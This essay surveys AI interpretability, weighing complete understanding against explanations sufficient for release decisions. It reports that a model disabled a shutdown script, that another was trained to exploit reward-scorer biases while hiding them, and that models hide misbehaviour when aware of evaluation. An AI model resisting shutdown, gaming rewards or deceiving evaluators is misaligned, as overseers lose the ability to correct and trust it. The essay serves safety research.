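# Sufficient explanation or complete understanding: what AI interpretability must achieve for safety and audits

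## What interpretability explains, and its two possible targets

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model's internal workings produce its behaviour. The field exists because of how developers make these models. A programmer writes ordinary software line by line and can usually say what each line is for. Developers of a language model instead design a process that trains a network on a great deal of text, and the network acquires abilities that no one put in by hand. Developers don't need to understand the mechanisms inside the network to do this, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases they don't understand them. Anthropic wrote of its own Claude models in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

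That is awkward for anyone who has to decide whether to release a model, repair it or pass it in an audit. They would like to know what is happening inside the model, and interpretability could aim to explain all of it or only enough for the decision at hand. Telling these two targets apart takes some background on what is inside a model and how researchers study it.

### From text to activations to output

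Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them in two steps. The first step, attention, moves information between tokens, so that the list for "plays" can include information from the name that came before it. The second step, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's list separately. It consists of neurons, units that each take a weighted sum of the numbers and pass the result through a non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero.

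Neither step overwrites the list. Each adds its result to it, so if h(k) is a token's list after layer k, then

h(k) = h(k−1) + attention output + MLP output

and the list at any depth is just the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call the numbers that a model computes at any internal step its activations. The weights are the fixed numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training has set and that determine what each step does. After the last layer an "unembedding" converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks a likely token, attaches it to the text and runs again to get the next one.

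*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) starts with a transformer that has no layers. This model embeds a token and then unembeds it, so it is the product of two matrices and can only predict the next token from the current one. A person can multiply the matrices and read the result as a table of token pairs, in which "Obama" is likely to follow "Barack". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, and nobody can write out such a table for it.

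The builders of a large model can print every weight and activation, but the numbers come without labels, and many of them mean nothing individually. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and get a model that behaves identically even though the numbers in the stream have changed. It therefore makes no sense to ask what the 500th number in the stream stands for. Neurons are more likely to have individual meanings, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, which makes training more likely to line a neuron up with a concept. Some neurons do line up this way, but most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

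### Features and circuits

One small example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, answers basketball. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologises that it can find no record of him. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how the two answers come about. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever the model is in a dialogue with a user. Unfamiliar names activate a second group, which strengthens the first. Names that the model has plenty of facts about activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model answer.

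A feature is a pattern in the activations that appears to represent a concept, in this example something like "I lack the information for this". A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation, in this example the three groups of features and the links between them.

Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If two features with directions u and v are active with strengths a and b, the activation is approximately a·u + b·v. Researchers measure a feature's strength by projecting the activation onto its direction. In a famous early example from word embeddings, subtracting "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". This picture is useful but only approximate. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists many representations that do not fit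 on a single line, and warns that a direction that controls refusal need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) supports this warning. It compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, so "the refusal feature" is shorthand for several directions. Refusals based on safety or content policy were closer to one another than to refusals for lack of ability, and all of them shared a common core. The apology about Michael Batkin and a refusal to advertise a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which gives off a toxic gas, may therefore share some machinery but still differ in ways that matter to someone trying to change one of them.

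### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the first clear demonstration, using networks small enough to draw. They trained a model to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were common, the model kept the two most important, gave each its own dimension and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, meaning each feature was absent four times out of five, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

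The features interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when one feature is fully on, its two neighbours appear to be about 31 per cent on. The other two come out negative, and the non-linear function removes them. If features are rare, two seldom occur together and the model can filter out the faint false signals, but the errors accumulate if features are common.

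This trade-off becomes much more favorable as the number of dimensions grows. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the resulting regime as one with far fewer features active at any moment than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of features.

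Superposition is less well established in large language models than in the toy model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports strong superposition in real models, whose prediction error falls roughly in inverse proportion to their width, much as the paper's own toy model predicts. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Either way, researchers who want to know what a model represents have to look for directions that don't correspond to any single neuron.

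### Finding features and testing them

The best-known tool for the search is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to reproduce each activation accurately by combining as few features as possible from a large learned dictionary. People (or other models) then label the features by reading the passages of text that activate them most. Ferrando and colleagues used this method in *Do I Know This Entity?* to find directions for known and unknown entities, before the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's MLP neurons with a relative of the autoencoder that has 30 million features. The replacement does not reproduce the original exactly, so they kept the difference as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret but which show how much is missing.

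Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which starts without a list of concepts, a probe starts with one concept chosen in advance. It is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a single property from activations. For the running example, they would collect activations from many questions about famous people and many about invented people, label them, and fit the classifier. Sharkey and colleagues describe the difference between the two methods as finding the roles of given components versus finding components for given roles. Probes take little compute to train, but they only establish that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

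To learn whether it does, researchers have to intervene, which means deliberately changing something inside the model and seeing how the output changes. When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a sport, such as chess, apparently at random. When they turned the same features down during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave words like "Hypothetical" instead of basketball. Adding or subtracting a direction in this way to change behaviour is called steering, and *Do I Know This Entity?* reports the same two effects, refusals about known entities and inventions about unknown ones. Two groups using different tools found much the same mechanism, which is better evidence than either result alone.

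The experiments did not fully match the circuit's predictions. Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many interventions worked only at strengths well above those that occur naturally. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism. Their partial account still helped explain an error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, as if the model had recognised only the name, and suppressing them far enough made it refuse.

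An explanation of a model, such as a circuit, is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model actually computes. A model's own explanations can sound plausible but be very unfaithful. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but Anthropic found two parallel paths inside the model, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Researchers therefore distinguish black-box evidence, which comes only from inputs and outputs and includes any reasoning the model writes down, from white-box evidence, which comes from weights and activations.

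### The reverse-engineering ambition and the two targets

When a compiler turns a program into a binary, a file of machine instructions, it discards the names and comments that made the program readable. A skilled programmer can sometimes still work out what the instructions are for. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues proposed studying transformers in the way a programmer might "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code". They hoped this would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in models that no one had built yet.

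"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Multiplying out the matrices turns a one-layer model into a sum of separate paths from input to output, each simple enough to study alone. The one-layer models held word-pair statistics and "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier word A makes C more likely after B. Two-layer models also developed "induction heads", attention components that look for an earlier occurrence of the present token and copy what followed it. The researchers wrote that they remained "a very long way" from fully reverse engineering large models. By 2025 the methods had been applied to a commercial model, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic said that a prompt of some tens of words took a few hours of human work.

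Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. These are two quite different targets for interpretability.

Complete understanding is an account of everything a model computes, detailed enough to predict its behaviour on any input. The ideal is older than language models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton described a strict sense of transparency in which a person can contemplate the entire model at once and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Even a large decision tree fails this standard. Reverse engineers aim for something somewhat less strict. Elhage and colleagues argued in their 2022 paper that if a model can be broken down into features that make sense independently, people can reason about it without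 holding all of it in their heads.

A sufficient explanation is good enough for a stated decision at a stated risk of error, even if much of the model stays unexplained. Suppose a developer wants to use the "known answer" features as an alarm for invented citations. The developer needs to know the alarm's sensitivity (the share of invented citations it catches) and its false-positive rate (the share of sound citations it flags), but not how the model adds 36 and 59.

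Researchers have proposed that explanations of this second kind should be actionable, falsifiable and scalable. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines actionable explanations as those that enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires explanations to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would prove them wrong. Explanations are scalable if the labour and computing they require stay manageable as models grow. Researchers still dispute whether an explanation with all three properties would be enough for safety, and whether a complete explanation is attainable at all.

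### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The decision also depends on the kind of danger. A model may have a dangerous capability, such as being able to give working instructions for a weapon, or a dangerous aim, which is something it tends to do or try for, such as deceiving its developers. The running example includes a harmless version of this distinction. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to name Michael Batkin's sport when asked in a dialogue, but says he plays pickleball when given a bare sentence to complete. Training changed the model's tendency to make up an answer but left its ability to do so intact.

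A single success shows that a model has a capability, but however often it fails, a better prompt might have worked. Barez and colleagues therefore hold that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. An absence claim, a claim that the model lacks some capability, aim or mechanism, needs a different kind of evidence.

An aim is harder to establish. One bad answer may be an accident, and a long run of good ones may reflect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Evidence of an aim must show what drives the model's choices across many situations, including those where it has reason to hide them. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden aim of pleasing the automatic scorers used in training by exploiting their known biases. Training had also penalised the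 model for mentioning those biases. One feature representing the biases was active in all 100 short dialogues the team tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the dialogue format.

A feature like that is not in itself an aim, since a model can represent a bias without acting on it. The other evidence came from the model's behaviour. The model had read that scorers like poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and it wrote more such verses as training went on, although nobody had trained it to write them. The investigators needed both observations to make their case, and they knew beforehand what they were looking for.

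## Is complete understanding possible, and is it needed?

The investigators who traced that hidden aim already knew what it was. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a tool that would let people find one without knowing what to look for. His April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares it to an MRI scanner precise enough to reveal a model's whole inner workings. Deception is one of his main reasons. A deceptive model may behave well whenever its developers are watching, so he thinks questioning it is about as reliable as asking people whether they are terrorists. He also wants to prevent jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving answers it normally withholds. Developers now discover these by trial and error, but if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all of them systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has.

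In his essay, Amodei bets that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Separately, he gives 2027 as Anthropic's target for being able to "reliably detect most model problems". That target is now between a month and a year away, depending on how one reads "by 2027". Meeting it would not require complete understanding. Similarly, a radiologist can find a tumour on an MRI scan without being able to explain how the brain produces speech. The check-up Amodei describes, with a high probability of catching deception, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks, is a case of sufficient explanation, though it still has no stated error rate.

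Amodei's own figures suggest that complete understanding is far off. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had catalogued at most about 3 per cent of Sonnet's concepts. He also expected there to be millions of circuits, of which researchers had found only a few.

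### Gao's defence of the full ambition

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal opinion piece from late 2025. He aims to "fully understand how neural networks work". He concedes that this might be impossible, but thinks the potential benefits make it worth trying.

His main argument is an analogy with debugging. A programmer can look for a fault by adding lines that print values as the program runs, guessing the cause from the output, and trying again. Each run gives only a few clues, and they can mislead. A debugger, which lets the programmer pause the program and inspect its state, often shows that several assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when rival hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour. For example, a model that is scheming, meaning that it hides aims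 of its own while appearing to cooperate, may behave just like one that is really cooperating.

He also wants knowledge that will still apply to future models. The most powerful ones will probably look very different from today's, and people who know why a safety method works have some idea which changes would break it. If they know only that it has worked so far, they have to look for a fix by trial and error when it fails.

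Gao argues that the goal is concrete enough to measure progress against. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature activates, replace the real activations with ones simulated from that explanation, and check whether the model still performs as well. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. The strictest tests of this sort currently give every method a score of zero, which Gao reads as room for progress, though it also shows how far the methods are from the goal.

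Researchers have made progress on easier tests. In 2022, a group explained how a small language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and they did not try to explain the MLPs. By late 2025, Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person could often understand the result fully in a day. However, the team trained new models for the purpose, forcing most of their weights to be zero. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. Even in his sparse models, neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. As a milestone, he hopes for an interpretable GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

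In the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a critic asked what "full understanding" could mean. If it means that one person could answer any question about a model unaided, it is unattainable, because models absorb more detail about the world than any human can hold in mind. If the person can look up the relevant parts and take as long as necessary, they would still need to know the whole model to be certain of even one answer, because they would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that overturns it. The remaining option is to accept good but fallible arguments, but the critic couldn't see why a project that does so should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

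The critic added that even fallible arguments are hard to get in practice. When researchers switch off a component, others often compensate ("self-repair"), so the component looks less important than it was. Some attention heads also reduce support for the answer the model eventually gives. A defender of Gao's view replied that shallower methods can achieve only so much. Once developers have a signal for bad behaviour, they will be tempted to optimise against it, and the model may then learn to hide the signal and keep the behaviour. With a deeper understanding, they could fix the cause.

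### Goodfire's case that neurons are already legible

How feasible Gao's goal is depends partly on how tangled networks are. If superposition is widespread, researchers have to work through a sparse autoencoder or something like it, and so study a substitute for the model. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now believes that the field misread the evidence for superposition, including evidence he helped to produce. In 2019 he and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. This became the original illustration of superposition. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from those neurons, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second example.

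The people who first studied the image model, InceptionV1, could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, with later architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, and he now judges 99 to 100 per cent of its last-layer neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, where the larger ones had several for particular kinds of car. On the superposition account, the smaller networks should instead have combined unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

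His evidence on language models is more preliminary. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started interpreted only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even on its most generous measure. He thinks many neurons that look mixed began with one concept and expanded from it. One of his examples first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

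Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on the chosen threshold. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the threshold determines whether it counts as having one function or several.

The most quoted figure in the debate comes from a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this "mixture-of-experts" model, each MLP layer is divided into many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9 per cent.

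They also had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons and tested whether the descriptions were useful. A judge model that had read a description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a test close to the one Gao proposes, they removed a neuron's activations and substituted ones simulated from its description. For strong activations, this reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. However, this result is for one neuron at a time and for the range where the neuron is easiest to describe.

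Other groups have independently found some of the same things. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its output is the same in both cases, though anyone who looked only at its inputs would think it mixed unrelated concepts. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

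The objections are mostly about how widely the results apply. The pruning figure comes from one model, and Tigges and colleagues did not prune its "shared expert", which processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) included the shared expert in the count and found that the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 8 per cent. The post also reports how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the increase in loss to 2.9 per cent or less. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token is about twenty times higher, at about 286,000 compared with about 14,000.

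For complete understanding, the number of neurons involved in a prediction matters more than their share of the total. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, explaining how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts a single token would take hundreds of thousands of lines.

The loss figure also depends on which texts the researchers used. Because it is an average, it can stay low while the model fails badly on a few rare inputs, which may be the ones a safety team cares about. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability largely because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself.

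Even with a perfect list of features, researchers would still need to learn how the features work together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies one obstacle to this. Features communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the weights link many unrelated pairs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these links went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Someone reading the weights would still see a strong connection and might mistake it for part of the mechanism. If researchers could reliably identify this interference, they could delete it and read the remaining weights. The paper works toward this in a one-layer transformer.

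Goodfire's results suggest that researchers can study the original network without translating it first. Complete understanding therefore looks more feasible than it did two years ago, though it still doesn't look close.

### DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main aim for a different reason: it was finding more value in other work. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. They argued that the field's useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding, that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive fairly soon. They held up Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example to follow. In that work, simple steering exposed misbehaviour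 that had been hidden by the model's awareness that it was being evaluated.

The team now measures its work by performance on proxy tasks. These are objective tasks that researchers can attempt on today's models to track progress towards a goal they cannot test directly, such as catching a future model that schemes. To check whether a task is a good proxy, the researchers ask whether success would persuade them that they were closer to the goal.

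The idea came from the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 working on. The team had judged them by how accurately they reproduced activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable, or for what purpose. The researchers think they learned far more once they tried autoencoders on practical tasks, where simpler methods often did as well or better.

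Their study of shutdown resistance shows that simple methods can be enough for such a task. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would be shut down before it had finished a set of maths problems, and gave it access to a script that it could disable to prevent this. Sometimes it disabled the script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it complied every time. This answered their question, so they did not go on to examine the model's activations.

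Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now" in a model's reasoning, so it does very well on a benchmark but misses strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy and the real goal could diverge, but gives no procedure for noticing when this has happened. Gao's worry about methods that work for unknown reasons also applies here, since a good score on today's models is weak evidence of how a method will do on a very different one.

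Smith and colleagues have not entirely abandoned the older aim. They still think sparse autoencoders are a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for, and they want better methods. They say they would welcome a complicated result from ambitious reverse engineering if it could be shown to work on an important task. They also think some of the field should continue doing basic science.

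The DeepMind researchers differ over how much interpretability research should be driven by curiosity from David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University and argued for such research that same month. The argument for it is that people can seldom predict how a fundamental discovery will be used. Newton could not have described the uses of mechanics before it existed, and if Darwin had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years, he would probably have chosen another subject. The DeepMind researchers accept that undirected work may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they think curiosity already attracts more researchers than its results justify. As a compromise, they suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then trying to show that the findings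 improve performance on some task.

This compromise suits small questions better than large ones. Someone studying whether and why superposition arises may have no results on any task for a year. But without such a check, researchers can spend months measuring reconstruction error, as the DeepMind team did.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team historically focused on a long-term programme to understand the mechanisms of models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey led the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the long-term programme's best-known results.

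One reason is that the company's safety staff need answers about particular cases of misbehaviour by Claude, some of which affected real people and systems. Another is that black-box evidence may be getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, developers need to read it from the activations.

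Lindsey keeps the basic science of how models think and how training generalises. The team also wants to describe what models do at several levels of abstraction instead of always starting from the smallest components. The team now responsible for Amodei's 2027 target therefore concentrates on catching problems and explaining them. This focus fits the target's wording better than the old programme did, because detecting most problems never required a complete account of the model.

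### Doubts about both targets

Some sceptics doubt that interpretability can provide either kind of explanation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large models are too complex to compress into anything a person could understand. A model with 32 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through roughly 10 gigabytes of text in forty years. Much of the model may be redundant, and an explanation need not list every weight, but it must leave out a great deal.

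An incomplete explanation is likely to leave out rare cases. One that correctly accounts for 99.9 per cent of a model's outputs could still miss everything the model does in one conversation out of ten thousand. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study models from the top down, starting with their overall behaviour and broad patterns in their representations, as people do with other complex systems.

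The compression argument is strong against one person completely understanding a model, but much weaker against a limited explanation, because an engineer who wants to know why a model invents citations can ignore nearly all of the model. Rare cases are also a problem for limited explanations, but they are at least as much of a problem for the top-down approach, which also summarises.

A more radical view is that tested behaviour is enough to justify trust, even without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because they had seen its effects in a great many patients. Passengers trust pilots because of their examinations and flying hours, without knowing how their brains work. Similarly, one could argue that if thorough tests show that a model behaves well, explaining its mechanisms is interesting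 but optional.

Unlike aspirin, an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested. Testing builds trust only if the thing tested behaves the same way afterwards, and this evaluation awareness undermines that assumption. The sceptic can reply that tests should be more realistic. That would be enough if testers could be sure that the model had not noticed the test, but this is hard to establish from its behaviour alone.

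*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also responds to the complaint that interpretability has contributed little to progress in AI. It gives examples of contributions. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for tracing a network's decisions to design what was then a leading image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. In each case researchers understood one mechanism well and most of the network poorly. The examples are evidence that interpretability is useful, but not that it has to be complete.

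### How a partly false model can explain

An explanation that leaves out most of a model and simplifies the rest will be partly false. Critics of explainable AI have argued that such explanations are only rationalisations, because they come from a second, simpler system that works differently from the one it is supposed to explain. This criticism seems to apply to the feature-based replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons.

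In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher points out that scientists routinely use simplified models that misrepresent what they describe. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by assuming that its molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false of every real gas, but the law still helps people understand why a sealed container may burst when heated, because the size of the molecules hardly matters for that purpose. Fleisher proposes treating the simplified systems of explainable AI as idealised models in the same sense, which can give genuine understanding of their target even though they misrepresent it.

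This defence applies to ambitious interpretability as much as to the pragmatic kind. Tigges and colleagues zero the weakest activations, and Turner and colleagues look for links they can safely delete, because they hope to find which details a reader can ignore. The defence is also a partial answer to Hendrycks and Hiscott, since leaving out details is not a fault in itself.

However, chemists know that the gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and near the point where a gas turns to liquid, and they have measured how large the errors are. Nobody has established comparable limits for most explanations of language models. Even the error nodes in the Haiku study cannot show whether the replacement missed anything important.

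### Disputes about feasibility and disputes about need

Experiments can settle much of the disagreement between Goodfire and its critics about feasibility. inneratom-ai plans to check Cammarata's 90 per cent figure by labelling neurons independently, and anyone with an open model could repeat the pruning on jailbreaks. The dispute between Gao and those who call full understanding unattainable is harder to test, because it depends partly on how full understanding is defined. One person will never be able to keep a whole frontier model in mind. It is not yet known whether people and machines together could produce a faithful account of one, even if nobody ever reads all of it.

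The DeepMind and Anthropic teams disagree with Gao mainly about whether complete understanding is needed. Both think other work is worth more at present, though neither says complete understanding is impossible. Their judgement depends heavily on how soon they expect dangerous systems to arrive. A method that matures in 2035 cannot inform a release decision in 2027. If dangerous systems are further off and built differently from today's, lasting knowledge becomes more valuable and Gao's case gets stronger.

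Showing that complete understanding is possible might not change the pragmatists' minds. Even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, the DeepMind team would still want to know which tasks the labels help with, and early results are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried neurons on practical problems. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

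Those who would rely on tested behaviour alone also disagree with everyone else about what is needed, and their position weakens as models get better at recognising tests and at reasoning without writing it down. This strengthens the case for examining a model's internals, but not for understanding everything in them. Complete understanding becomes hard to avoid only when someone wants certainty that nothing in the unexamined part of a model would change the answer. A developer who can accept some risk doesn't need that certainty, but does need a way to estimate how much risk the unexamined part carries.

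## Explanations that support a decision

How much risk a developer can accept depends on what each possible mistake would cost. Suppose, as a made-up example, that releasing a dangerous model would cost 100 units and needlessly withholding a sound one would cost 1. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of 100p and withholding it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Release is the cheaper choice when

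100p < 1 − p, that is, when p < 1/101

or just under 1 per cent.

If the developer starts with an estimate of 20 per cent, months of work on the model's internals might bring it down to 3 per cent. The developer would have learned a great deal but should still withhold the model, because the average loss would be 3 units from releasing it and only 0.97 from withholding it. If a much smaller finding then lowered the estimate to 0.5 per cent, the developer should release the model. For this decision, an explanation only has to show whether the estimate should be above or below 1 per cent.

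An explanation is therefore sufficient for a decision when no available investigation could improve the choice enough to be worth doing. Requiring that no further knowledge could change the choice would be too strict. At 0.5 per cent, a developer who learned everything about the model would still find it dangerous one time in 200, and would then withhold it. Suppose one more study would settle the question for certain but cause a loss of 0.2 units. A developer who skips it can expect to lose 100p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and this is more than 0.2 when p is between 0.2 and 80 per cent. The study is worth doing only within that range, because outside it the developer already knows enough. Real studies can be wrong, so one that caused the same loss would be worth doing over a narrower range.

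Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability of disease above which they should treat as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Withholding a model corresponds to treating, with B = 100 and H = 1. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a 2013 study from Burkina Faso, applies the same reasoning to tests, which are worth doing only if the result might change what the doctor does.

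Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. If "dangerous" means that a model has a hidden aim, the loss of 100 should be an average that includes the cases where the aim never does any harm. If it means that the model would cause a disaster, the probability already allows for those cases. Djulbegovic and colleagues also add a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment. Developers and the public may weigh harms differently too. If all the harm fell on other people and a developer counted only a tenth of it, the ratio would be 10 to 1, and the developer would release the model whenever the probability that it was dangerous was below about 9 per cent.

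In practice, a developer may only be able to say that p is between 0.1 and 5 per cent. The threshold is still useful, because it shows that the estimate is not yet good enough to justify a release.

### Presence, cause and absence

A decision may depend on a claim that a problem exists, that something in particular caused it, or that there is no such problem. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited a paper to Andrej Karpathy, that one answer was enough to show that the model sometimes misattributes papers. To show that "known answer" features caused the error, researchers had to suppress those features in an experiment. Neither the answer nor the experiment comes close to showing that the model never misattributes papers on other subjects.

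A developer needs evidence of a problem to justify withholding a model. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one, that evidence can be weak, because even a 2 per cent chance of danger is too high. Repairing a fault requires some knowledge of its cause, or at least of what to change to make it stop. Releasing the model requires evidence that it has no dangerous problems, and under the same assumption that evidence must be strong. An explanation of one fault may therefore be enough to fix it but add almost nothing to the case for release.

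### Explanations that people can act on

Orgad and colleagues count interpretability work as actionable only if it guides decisions that people would not otherwise have made, which is close to the condition in the release example. A finding that changes no decision may be good science without being actionable in this sense.

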